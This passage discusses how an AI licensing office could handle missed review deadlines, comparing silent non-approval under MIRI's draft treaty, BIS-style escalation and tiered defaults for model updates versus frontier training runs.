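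Many license laws have a similar effect without mentioning refusal. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a run in the restricted range needs written approval, so a developer cannot start one if the authority does not respond. That developer may be worse off than one that was refused, because it has no decision to appeal.

Escalation passes a late case to someone more senior, as when BIS refers an unresolved application to the President. This works best for disputes in which the facts have been gathered and someone only has to decide. It does little for an application that no team has started reviewing, since a cabinet secretary can't do the technical review. BIS's 90-day limit has not prevented the long waits that companies reported to CSIS, although some of that time may not count toward the limit.

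An AI licensing office could use different defaults for different applications when it misses a review deadline. Automatic approval after a few weeks would suit small updates to models that officials already know, because mistakes there are less likely to be serious and random audits could catch some of them. A new frontier model's training run should stay on hold after the deadline, and the case should go to an official who can move reviewers from other work, hire outside experts or allow a first stage of training up to a lower compute limit. That official could handle 7 late cases a year. With 27, or about one every two weeks, another review team would help the office more than a better deadline.
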